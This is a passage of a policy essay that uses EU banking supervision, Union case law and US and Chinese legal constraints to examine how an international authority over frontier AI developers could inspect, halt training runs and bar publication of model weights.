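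An AI authority could easily copy this method if its founding agreement left technical choices to the supervisor. Members might, for example, agree that developers must test a model "adequately" before release. The authority would have to apply every definition of "adequately" that national parliaments wrote into law, but it could replace differing definitions with a single one if the agreement left the matter to supervisors.

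### What stayed national and what it cost

The ECB can declare that a bank is failing, but it does not decide what happens next. A separate body, the Single Resolution Board, can restructure the bank under common rules if it finds that this serves the public interest. Otherwise, the bank goes through insolvency under national law.

On 23 June 2017 the ECB found that two banks in north-eastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, were failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board saw no public interest in using the common rules, because it did not expect the failures to threaten financial stability. Two days later, the Italian government wound up both banks under Italian law. It sold their healthy parts to a larger bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, for one euro, contributed about €4.8 billion in cash and offered up to €12 billion in guarantees.

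Under the common rules, investors would normally have had to absorb losses equal to at least 8 per cent of a bank's liabilities before the government could rescue it. Italian insolvency law had no such condition, so shareholders and holders of riskier bonds took losses but ordinary bondholders did not. The Italian government argued that a disorderly failure would seriously harm the regional economy, and the Commission accepted this when it approved the aid. Within a few days, European bodies had therefore judged the failures too minor for a common rescue but serious enough to justify public money. Earlier that month, the Single Resolution Board had sold Spain's failed Banco Popular to Santander under the common rules without public money.

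The government's defenders could reasonably argue that many of the bondholders were ordinary savers and that a harsher solution might have spread panic. But that is an argument about whom to protect, and it means the outcome depended on national law and politics after the common supervisor had finished its work.

National law sometimes prevented the outcome that the European bodies expected. In February 2018 the ECB declared that ABLV, a Latvian bank facing American accusations of money laundering, and its Luxembourg subsidiary were failing. The parent went into liquidation, but a Luxembourg court refused to wind up the subsidiary because it did not meet the conditions in national law. The subsidiary survived, in a kind of suspension, until 2019.

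Deposit insurance stayed national too. Every country guarantees €100,000 per depositor at each bank, but each has its own fund to pay for it. The Commission proposed a common scheme in 2015, but governments have never agreed on it, largely because those with healthier banks feared paying for the failures of others. If a French bank has a subsidiary in Belgium, Belgium's fund would have to repay the subsidiary's depositors. The Belgian government therefore has a reason to want cash kept in Belgium, even if the group as a whole would be safer with the freedom to move it. Having a common supervisor for the whole group doesn't remove that reason.

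### Why the rules came first for money laundering

The EU chose the opposite order, common rules before direct supervision, for its Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which opened in Frankfurt in July 2025. A single rulebook is due to apply from July 2027, covering matters such as how to check customers and identify a company's real owners. The authority starts directly supervising about 40 high-risk financial groups in 2028. Until then, it is writing technical standards, hiring staff and preparing to choose the groups.

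Earlier EU laws on money laundering were mostly directives that set minimum standards, which countries implemented differently. About €200 billion passed through foreign customers' accounts at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, a Danish lender, between 2007 and 2015, and investigators found much of it suspicious. The Danish and Estonian supervisors later disagreed about which of them should have stopped it. There was a similar gap at ABLV, where the ECB supervised the bank's finances but Latvia's authorities were responsible for stopping money laundering.

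The Commission wanted the rulebook in place before direct supervision because the new authority would otherwise have had to judge the same customer check under up to 27 national laws. A supervisor can usually tell that a bank has too little capital even when the formulas for measuring it differ slightly, but whether a bank has broken a rule on checking customers depends much more on exactly what the rule required.

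Governments also had more time to write rules on money laundering than on banking. In June 2012, with Spain's banks in trouble, euro-area leaders agreed that their rescue fund could put money directly into banks only after a common supervisor was in place. They needed one quickly and could not wait for their parliaments to rewrite banking law. Money laundering had gone on for decades without threatening the euro, so governments could start more slowly, although the delay has also helped criminals.

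Even the new rulebook is not completely uniform. It limits cash payments for goods and services to €10,000, but a country may set a lower limit. This doesn't hinder the common authority, because a stricter limit in France doesn't prevent it from checking a bank in Ireland.

For AI, the case for writing rules first is strongest where the authority will punish companies for breaking precise duties, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours. The ECB's approach of supervising first suits broader judgements, such as whether a developer protects its model weights well enough from theft. A competent inspector can recognise bad security before every country has defined it identically, and waiting for a shared definition would leave the weights exposed.

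### How the AI Act divides supervision

The EU's AI Act also divides supervision between a central and a national level, but it does so by product. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with them. If a Spanish firm uses an American company's model in software that ranks job applicants, the AI Office supervises the model and a Spanish authority supervises the software.

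Some problems fall on both sides of this line. Suppose the software rejects too many women, and the Spanish authority suspects that the cause is in the model. If it cannot get the information it needs from the American developer, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If they worked in a joint team, as banking supervisors do, the Spanish and central officials would be looking at the same file.

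The original AI Act allowed the AI Office to monitor a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model. The 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, make the Office the only supervisor of most such systems, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. Governments kept exceptions for areas such as policing, border control, courts and financial institutions. The Commission had also proposed giving the Office responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

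A firm that builds its own model has a European supervisor for its whole product. This makes sense for companies like OpenAI and Google, which would otherwise have had to explain one product to both European and national authorities. But it also gives companies a slightly odd choice, because a competitor that rents a model has a national supervisor even if its product does the same job. The AI Office also has no general power to take over a national authority's case, whereas the ECB can take over supervision of a small bank.

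National authorities can order companies to correct or withdraw a dangerous system in their own country. They then notify the other countries, and if nobody objects within three months, every country must take appropriate measures against the system. A three-month wait may be acceptable for recruitment software, but it would be far too long for a system that helped people attack power stations.

Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. Spain had already founded a dedicated agency, but Germany's cabinet did not approve a bill giving most of the work to its telecommunications regulator until February 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. This gave the authorities more time, but it also means nobody yet knows how well they will enforce those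 duties.

*From principles to practice* (Borgogno and Perrazzelli, 2025) describes how some countries had prepared by late 2024. The Netherlands had created a forum of eight authorities that had met ten times since July 2023. The Dutch department that coordinates algorithm supervision received €1 million in 2023, and its funding was due to rise to €3.6 million by 2026. France had set up a network in which ministers and heads of regulators meet every four months and technical staff meet monthly. Italy's draft law gave the coordinating role to its cybersecurity and digital agencies. Each arrangement is defensible, but a company asking about the same hiring tool would have to approach a different kind of body in each country.

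Banks are a special case under the AI Act because a country's financial supervisors normally also check the AI that banks use in their financial services, and pass anything relevant to the ECB. An official who already knows how a bank approves loans is well placed to notice when its AI approves them badly. This is a good reason for a common AI authority to let countries keep their existing specialist regulators for particular uses.

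### AI proposals based on financial supervision

Borgogno and Perrazzelli, who work at the Bank of Italy but write in a personal capacity, don't expect the major powers to agree on a common AI law soon. They propose that each country's supervisors of finance, data protection, competition, telecommunications and intellectual property first learn to work together on large language models, then share knowledge, data and tools with their counterparts abroad. A small version of this already exists in the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation, which first met in June 2023 with groups of regulators from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland.

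Regulators can learn from one another at little cost and with almost no new law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) offers some support for this by describing "experimentalist governance", in which independent regulators watch one another's results and copy what works. The approach suits a subject where nobody is sure which tools are best. But such a network can't enforce anything. An Australian official can teach a Dutch colleague how to test a chatbot, but cannot hand over a company's confidential files if Australian law forbids it.

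*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared, such as the same bad mortgages. Supervision of these shared risks is called macro-prudential. Mehta thinks AI companies also share risks, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar models elsewhere before any company notices.

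His design covers models that developers use inside their own companies. Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a national coordinator, which would pass them to specialists who can respond. The coordinator would also require stronger precautions for riskier models, much as international banking standards require more capital for riskier loans. One of the measures it would use is

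ECAR = C × A × R

where ECAR is "effective compute-at-risk", C is the model's effective training compute, A is how autonomously it can act and R is how many systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. For an invented model with C = 10^26 FLOP, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5, the result is 4 × 10^25. If a second country's coordinator scored the model's autonomy at 0.4, the result would halve, and the developer could face weaker precautions there for the same model.

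Another measure counts expert testing:

CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α)

where CRTH is "cumulative red-team hours", h is the hours each tester worked, ι is the tester's independence and α is the tester's access to the model. Mehta's illustrative figures for α are 1.0 for full access to the weights and 0.2 for an ordinary customer connection. If testers with an independence score of 0.9 work for 500 hours with full access, they add 450 to the total. If a country's secrecy law forces them to use a customer connection, the same hours add only 90. The model would then need larger precautions purely because of where the testing took place.

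Mehta proposes standard scoring tables, which would solve the first of these problems but not the second. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors found that banks chose flattering assumptions when calculating their own risks. Under the latest international standards, a bank's own method therefore may not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method.

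Under Mehta's design, each jurisdiction would run its own coordinator, with no single global regulator. The coordinators would share a reporting format and recognise one another's work. Mehta bases this on the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards that national authorities put into effect. But European governments put those standards into law with more than 160 options, so a similar arrangement for AI could leave its members with the kind of differences between national rules that the ECB spent years correcting.

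He acknowledges that the banking comparison has limits. Accountants can check that a bank's books balance, but no comparable check exists for an AI model's capabilities. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, while AI companies face no similar discipline. AI also changes in weeks or months, and central bank lending cannot protect the world from a harmful model. A reporting system would still be useful because it could reveal that the same failure had appeared at several companies. Calculating precise precautions from the scores is harder to justify until somebody has tested whether the scores predict real incidents.

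### Differences that stop a supervisor

Banking experience suggests that a common AI supervisor could tolerate considerable variation in how countries organise supervision, but would have much more trouble with differences that prevent it from seeing what a company is doing or making the company stop. The last column of the table is inferred from the banking cases.

| Difference between members | How the ECB handles it | Effect on an AI supervisor |
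|---|---|---|
| Type of national regulator | Joint teams and common instructions | Tolerable |
| Technical choices left to supervisors | One choice for all | Removable without new laws |
| Details fixed in national statutes | Applies each country's version | Slower work and more lawsuits |
| Secrecy rules | EU law overrides them for its requests | Stops it if nothing overrides them |
| Entry to premises | Right of entry, with limited review by national judges | Stops it if a country can refuse |
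| Power to halt an activity | Own powers, or instructions to national authorities | Stops it if no authority has the power |
| Insolvency law | None; national law applies | Can undo its decisions when a company fails |

In practice, secrecy rules are the first problem, because a supervisor needs information before it can know where to inspect. Banks and their staff cannot refuse the ECB's requests on grounds of professional secrecy, and supplying the information doesn't count as a breach. AI developers would raise similar objections about training methods and customer data, and some governments would object as well. China's data security law, for instance, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official permission. Members could keep different trade-secret laws if each contained the same exception for the authority and the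 same penalties for officials who leaked what they learned.

The ECB can inspect a bank's offices, without warning if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the ECB's decision is authentic and that any use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not reconsider whether the inspection is needed or demand the ECB's file, and only the EU's court can decide whether the inspection was lawful. Countries can therefore keep their own courts and procedures without each getting a veto over inspections.

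The AI Office has less power than this over model developers. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, but the AI Act gives it no express right to enter a developer's offices or data centres. Those powers may be enough to answer many questions about a finished model, but they would not be enough to discover an undeclared training run, since a developer is unlikely to provide access to a model it denies having.

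The ECB can also restrict a bank's business, remove its managers or withdraw its licence. If the ECB needs a power that only a national authority has, it can instruct that authority to use it. This works despite many differences between countries, but only if somebody in each country has the power. To stop a dangerous training run, a common AI authority could send its order through a ministry in one country and an independent agency in another. It would have nobody to instruct in a country where no law allowed anyone to stop a run.

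Before the ECB supervises banks in a country outside the euro, that country must pass a law obliging its own authority to carry out the ECB's requests. The ECB normally gives the authority at least 48 hours to act, but can shorten this to prevent irreparable damage. An AI agreement could use the same clause. The Carige case is a reason to write the grounds for a halt directly into the agreement and have every country adopt the identical text, so that a developer could not contest an urgent order by pointing to a difference between national versions.

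AI proposals rarely address insolvency, but the case of the Veneto banks suggests that they should. Suppose the authority has stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and the developer then runs out of money. In many countries, an insolvency administrator would have to raise as much as possible for the creditors, and the model's weights might be the company's most valuable asset. To prevent a careless sale, members would need one common rule that the authority's restrictions stay attached to the weights and bind the administrator and any buyer. Their insolvency laws could otherwise differ.

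## Making decisions binding inside each country

Suppose a common authority orders three developers, one each in France, the United States and China, to suspend the same model. An ordinary treaty binds governments, so each government would have to enforce the order on its own developer. The developers would have no legal duty to comply until national law gave them one. If a government did nothing, the other members could complain to it, but they could not take the developer to court. Members of the European Union have mostly closed this gap among themselves, largely through court rulings.

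### How a European decision reaches a company

Direct effect lets people and companies rely on EU law in a national court without waiting for a national statute. It dates from a 1963 dispute over a resin that a Dutch company, Van Gend & Loos, imported from West Germany. Mańko (2023), in *60 years of Van Gend & Loos*, recounts that the Dutch duty was 3 per cent when the Treaty of Rome took effect and later rose to 8 per cent, although the treaty prohibited increases. The company sued in a Dutch tribunal, which asked the Court of Justice whether a private importer could rely on the treaty.

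Three of the six governments in the European Economic Community thought that importers could not enforce its founding treaty in national courts. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) records Belgium's view that this was a question of Dutch constitutional law for a Dutch court, and Germany's view that the treaty only obliged governments to act. The Commission replied that the treaty had to apply uniformly, so its effect could not depend on each country's constitution. The Court agreed with the Commission, which allowed importers to enforce the treaty in national courts.

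A rule has direct effect only if a judge can apply it as it stands. A judge could apply "Do not publish this model's weights before 1 March", but "take appropriate steps on AI safety" is too vague. An AI authority would also want to issue decisions rather than directives, because a decision can impose duties on the company it is addressed to, while a directive cannot do so by itself.

Primacy means that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Flaminio Costa refused to pay a small electricity bill because he thought Italy had broken the treaty by nationalising the industry. Italy's constitutional court had held earlier in 1964 that a later Italian statute overrode the treaty, but the European Court of Justice held in *Flaminio Costa v ENEL* (1964) that members had permanently limited their sovereign rights. According to EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*, primacy applies to national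 acts of every kind, from statutes to circulars. In a 1978 case about inspection fees on French beef, the Court told national judges to set aside a conflicting law themselves, without waiting for their parliament or constitutional court to remove it. If an AI authority's decisions had primacy, a parliament could not free a national developer from a publication ban by passing a new law.

National courts keep their readings of EU law consistent by referring questions to the Court of Justice. Any national court may refer a question, and one whose decision can't be appealed normally must. An answer takes about a year and a half. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU act invalid, but a national judge with serious doubts about an act's validity can suspend a national measure based on it until the Court rules. This is a sensible safeguard for most disputes, but if a judge suspended a ban on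 publishing model weights, the developer could publish them immediately, and the Court's ruling would come too late to prevent the release.

As a last step, the Commission can fine a company. National authorities check only that the decision is authentic, then collect the money under their own procedures. Those procedures may differ between countries, but no national authority can reconsider the fine. The fine is much harder to collect outside Europe, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties.

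Governments can also face fines. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges, and halved the rate in 2023. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted about €320 million from EU funds due to Poland. An AI authority with no money to distribute would have to withhold something else, such as test results or chips.

Similar statutes in each country would not guarantee uniform rules, because courts can read the same words differently. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made airlines liable for passengers' bodily injuries. After hijackers took an Air France plane to Entebbe in 1976, Israel's Supreme Court held that the convention also covered psychological harm. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that it did not cover purely psychological harm, in a case brought by passengers whose plane had lost all its engines before landing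 safely. Both courts had studied the same French text, and no higher court could settle the disagreement. Courts could also disagree about what counts as "releasing" a dangerous model under a treaty that banned it, and developers would publish wherever judges read the ban most narrowly.

### Where European decisions lose their force

A shared court can also limit what a common body may do. In the 1950s the High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel firm, challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that a court could review, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy. For decades lawyers read this rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, as a warning against giving European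 agencies much power.

The Court relaxed it in 2014, in case C-270/12. An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave an agency too much discretion, but the Court disagreed. The agency could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had effects across borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary. Because Parliament and the Council had set these conditions and a court could check them, the agency could use its own judgement within them and bind everyone in the market.

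The AI Office avoids most of this problem because it is part of the Commission. A separate AI agency could probably suspend a hosted model if the law specified which test results or incidents justified it. A general power to decide how much risk society should accept looks much closer to what the Court rejected in 1958, so the agency's founders would have to set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

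Ministers can also decline to use the powers they have. By 2003 France and Germany had deficits of around 4 per cent of GDP, above the limit of 3 per cent, and the Commission recommended moving both a step closer to fines. Too few finance ministers voted in favour. On 25 November they instead adopted conclusions that put the procedure on hold while the two governments promised to improve. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court annulled those conclusions because ministers had invented a step outside the rules. But it refused to treat their failure to adopt the recommendation as a decision it could annul. Neither country paid a fine, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules. This is an argument for having an AI authority's suspensions take effect unless a majority votes against them, so that a deadlock does not favour the developer.

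In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court went further and refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling. The ruling, from 2018, had approved the European Central Bank's programme of buying government and other public bonds, which by May 2020 had exceeded €2 trillion. The German judges called the ruling incomprehensible because they thought neither the bank nor the Court of Justice had properly weighed the programme's economic side effects. If the bank did not do so within three months, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

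The dispute over the bond purchases ended without settling whether the German or the EU court had the last word. The European Central Bank gave the Bundesbank documents to pass to the German government and parliament, and in July 2020 the parliament declared itself satisfied. The Bundesbank went on buying bonds. In 2021 the German court rejected a request to enforce its judgment more strictly. The Commission opened a case against Germany that June and closed it in December, after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law. Leaving the question open mattered less for bonds, which the Bundesbank could sell later, than it would for published model weights, which can't be recalled.

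### What the United States would have to change

American courts do not automatically enforce an international decision, even when the United States has agreed to obey it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American authorities had failed to tell José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, and 50 other Mexicans about their right to contact their consulate. It said the United States had to review their convictions, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the ruling was not enforceable in American courts because Congress had passed no law making it so. The court also held that the president could not make it enforceable on his own, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

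An AI treaty would therefore need an implementing statute and the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majority in the new Senate at 56 to 44, so even if they all voted for the treaty, they would need 11 Republicans. Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, but 60 senators would normally have to agree to end debate, and the president would still have to want to join.

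The statute could give an American regulator broad powers. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for failing this test since 1935. Delegating to an international body is riskier. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions about a pesticide by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, were not law in American courts. It ruled this way partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts about giving an international body legislative power. It is safer for the authority to make a finding and for US law to require an American official to issue a matching order within, say, 24 hours.

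Congress may weaken such a duty when writing it into law. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors into American plants, with a warrant if the owner objects. But it also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI authority could probably still work with some delay at a military site, but not with a similar exception to the ban on publishing dangerous weights.

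Free speech is a more serious obstacle to that ban than to orders about hosted models. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it before publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the question stayed open.

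Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning the way programmers read code to learn how something works. A ban on publishing weights would also target what a computer can do with them. Publishers could respond that researchers study weights and learn from them, and the US Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Even if weights are speech, a narrow ban might survive. Courts upheld the 1998 US ban on code for breaking copy protection because it targeted what the code did.

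Under US law, requiring approval before publication is harder to defend than punishing publication afterwards. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, and to go to court and bear the burden of proof if it wanted to keep a film off the screen. The judge then had to rule promptly. An American version of release approval should have the same safeguards. A rule that every open model must spend months as a hosted service first would be vulnerable to legal challenge, so Congress would have to limit it to models with demonstrated dangerous capabilities.

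### State laws and federal pre-emption

Pre-emption, the American counterpart of primacy, means that federal law displaces state law. Congress has not agreed to pre-empt state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state rules such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the FTC has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's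 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The objection looks strong after *Medellín*, which also concerned a president acting without Congress.

The administration can still stop a state law by persuasion. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill on frontier models was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

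The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is close to maximum harmonisation. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would make the Act a minimum-harmonisation law. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the change.

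Industry and the states disagree about whether such a floor is enough. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that states might define AI products differently and that small firms would suffer most. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to handle issues like fraud and children's safety. None of the three panellists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

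A common authority needs less federal pre-emption of state law than the industry wants. If federal law prohibits publishing a dangerous model, it doesn't matter if Utah has no such rule or California demands an extra report. Congress would need to override only state laws that obstruct the authority's work, such as one forbidding companies to share data with inspectors. Congress would also have to pay for federal enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. The authority could therefore instruct the federal government, as the European Central Bank instructs national authorities, but those instructions could not be passed down to state officials.

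### Inspection in China without independent courts

China's government could probably make a developer obey faster than any other member could. The difficulty would come if the government or the Communist Party did not want the order carried out. The constitution bars administrative bodies, organisations and individuals from interfering with the courts, but in practice party committees oversee judges, prosecutors and police. In 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, publicly told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. Chinese companies and citizens sue officials and sometimes win, mostly against local government, but it is hard to imagine a judge ordering a leading AI company to admit foreign inspectors after the party had decided to keep them out.

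Whatever the statute said, entry would therefore depend on continuing political consent, much as sending stored data to foreign law enforcement already does. Local staff could also be detained. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Chinese engineers working for an AI inspectorate would need immunity that the security services respected, and no Chinese court could guarantee that they would.

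Outside pressure has sometimes worked where a lawsuit would not. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove such companies from American exchanges if the refusal continued for three years. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and the inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing audit files. That December they reported complete access. This is encouraging, but the access covers only company accounts and lasts only as long as the threat of removal. China would probably accept much greater losses before it opened a laboratory with military uses.

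An AI authority could similarly decide in advance that a country would automatically lose specified benefits if inspectors could not enter a declared site within a fixed time. The authority would not have to prove that anything was wrong inside, or win a case before judges who could not rule against the party.

### Binding orders and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The signatories said that "over time, it may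 make sense" to turn these steps into law.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", compels nothing. Its author worked on agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's key sentence says only that the companies "believe" each "should" adopt the controls, which does not oblige them to do so. The word "will" appears only in a promise to hold regular meetings on standards. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each of the six companies could pass a different audit.

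| | Commission decision under the AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Any developer with a general-purpose model on the EU market | Nobody; six companies volunteered |
| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | An auditor each company chooses |
| What follows a refusal | A fine that national authorities must collect | No penalty |
| Who settles a dispute | The Court of Justice | Nobody |
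| How long it took | Over five years from the proposed law to enforcement powers | About three months from signature to the first deadlines |

The last row is the best argument for the accord, because voluntary terms can be agreed quickly and models change faster than parliaments legislate. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, and to aim for a first board committee meeting by the same date. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a "significant positive step". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has asked for slower development, called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

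This defence has some historical support. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to stock-market trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision began by agreement before statute made it compulsory. They recommend publication first, then contracts that let an outsider stop a project, then law. They also want every commitment to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping power that somebody has used or tested. The December deadlines supply the dates, but nothing in the accord gives an outsider the power to stop a model, so it has not reached the second stage.

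Public promises can acquire some legal force in the United States, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive customers. Facebook's broken privacy promises led to an FTC order in 2012, and its violations of that order led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a current FTC investigation of several AI companies for possible deception. A company that announced an audit and never held one would risk an FTC case. But it could avoid that risk by promising less, and even a company penalised for a misleading statement could keep a dangerous model available.

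Voluntary cooperation can also expose companies to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and that regular meetings on standards could raise the same concern. A binding order would give companies a much better defence, because each would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals.

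### The legal minimum members would share

Members could keep their constitutions and most of their procedures, but four parts of their law would have to match closely enough for the authority's orders to work in every member country. This list is an inference from the cases above.

Inspectors need a right to enter offices and data centres in every member country. The United States would normally require a warrant if the owner refused, which is acceptable if a judge can issue one the same day on proof that the site is on the authority's list. Other members could allow entry without a judge's approval. The common text should set the maximum delay, specify which records and machines inspectors may examine, and require the company to preserve logs from the moment it learns of the visit.

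A developer's secrets need protection abroad as well as at home. International officials often have immunity from national courts, so an official who leaked secrets could go unpunished even if every member country had the same law against it. The founding agreement would have to require the authority to lift that immunity when there was good evidence of a leak, and to compensate the developer. Without these requirements, companies would have a fair reason to resist inspection.

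A company must also be able to challenge an order in court. The European model, in which only one court can annul a common decision, is the best protection against conflicting rulings, but the United States would be unlikely to let such a court decide American companies' constitutional rights. A workable division would have a common tribunal decide whether the authority followed its rules and had enough evidence, while national judges would check that the order was genuine and consistent with basic rights. Every member would need to require that the weights stay unpublished until the courts have finished. To make this fair to developers, the tribunal should have to rule within weeks.

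Penalties can differ in form if they deter about equally. A company that cares only about money will obey if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authority catches a violation, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by the violation. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $200 million and the authority catches half of such releases. The fine then has to exceed $400 million. If one member catches only a fifth of them, its fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter as well. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low in either case, while the AI Act's fines rise with turnover and could be high enough for the largest companies.

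Fines do little against a group that gives model weights away and has no revenue, so each member would also need to make unapproved publication a crime for the individuals responsible. Its courts would need to be able to issue an order within hours to stop an announced upload. Prison terms could vary between countries, but every member would have to be willing to prosecute its own citizens or extradite them.

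## Rival powers and countries outside the authority

Compute and model-release laws would bind only the countries that passed them. European integration worked despite the same limit because its members were allies and no outsider could make it fail. American troops protected Western Europe, and by 1955 all six founders belonged to NATO, so none had to fear that a partner would use the coal and steel rules to prepare an attack. Britain later kept the pound, which did the euro no serious harm. When France boycotted Council meetings for seven months in 1965 and 1966, it could only delay decisions, and trade continued. France returned after winning what amounted to a veto over matters of vital national interest.

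An AI authority would have neither advantage. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the two governments treat each other as military rivals. If either country stayed out, its companies could publish weights that were illegal in every member country, or train larger models than the authority allowed.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Finland and Norway launched the appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the IAEA,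 according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the appeal doesn't mention licences or refusals, and "enable verification" could mean anything from inspectors to a shared laboratory.

Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the first version of the call. The Dutch government published a copy the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counts 21 signatory countries and names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign.

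Britain, France and Japan did sign a milder text on 9 November, with six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results. Developers promise to keep the ability to shut down models within their control, even during training. The declaration proposes no new institution and leaves safety standards to national authorities. CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). That criticism is fair, but a common authority would need comparable test results, and countries can start producing them without a treaty.

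Six days later the United States signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes the declaration as part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, and reports that Germany, the Netherlands and others expected to sign soon.

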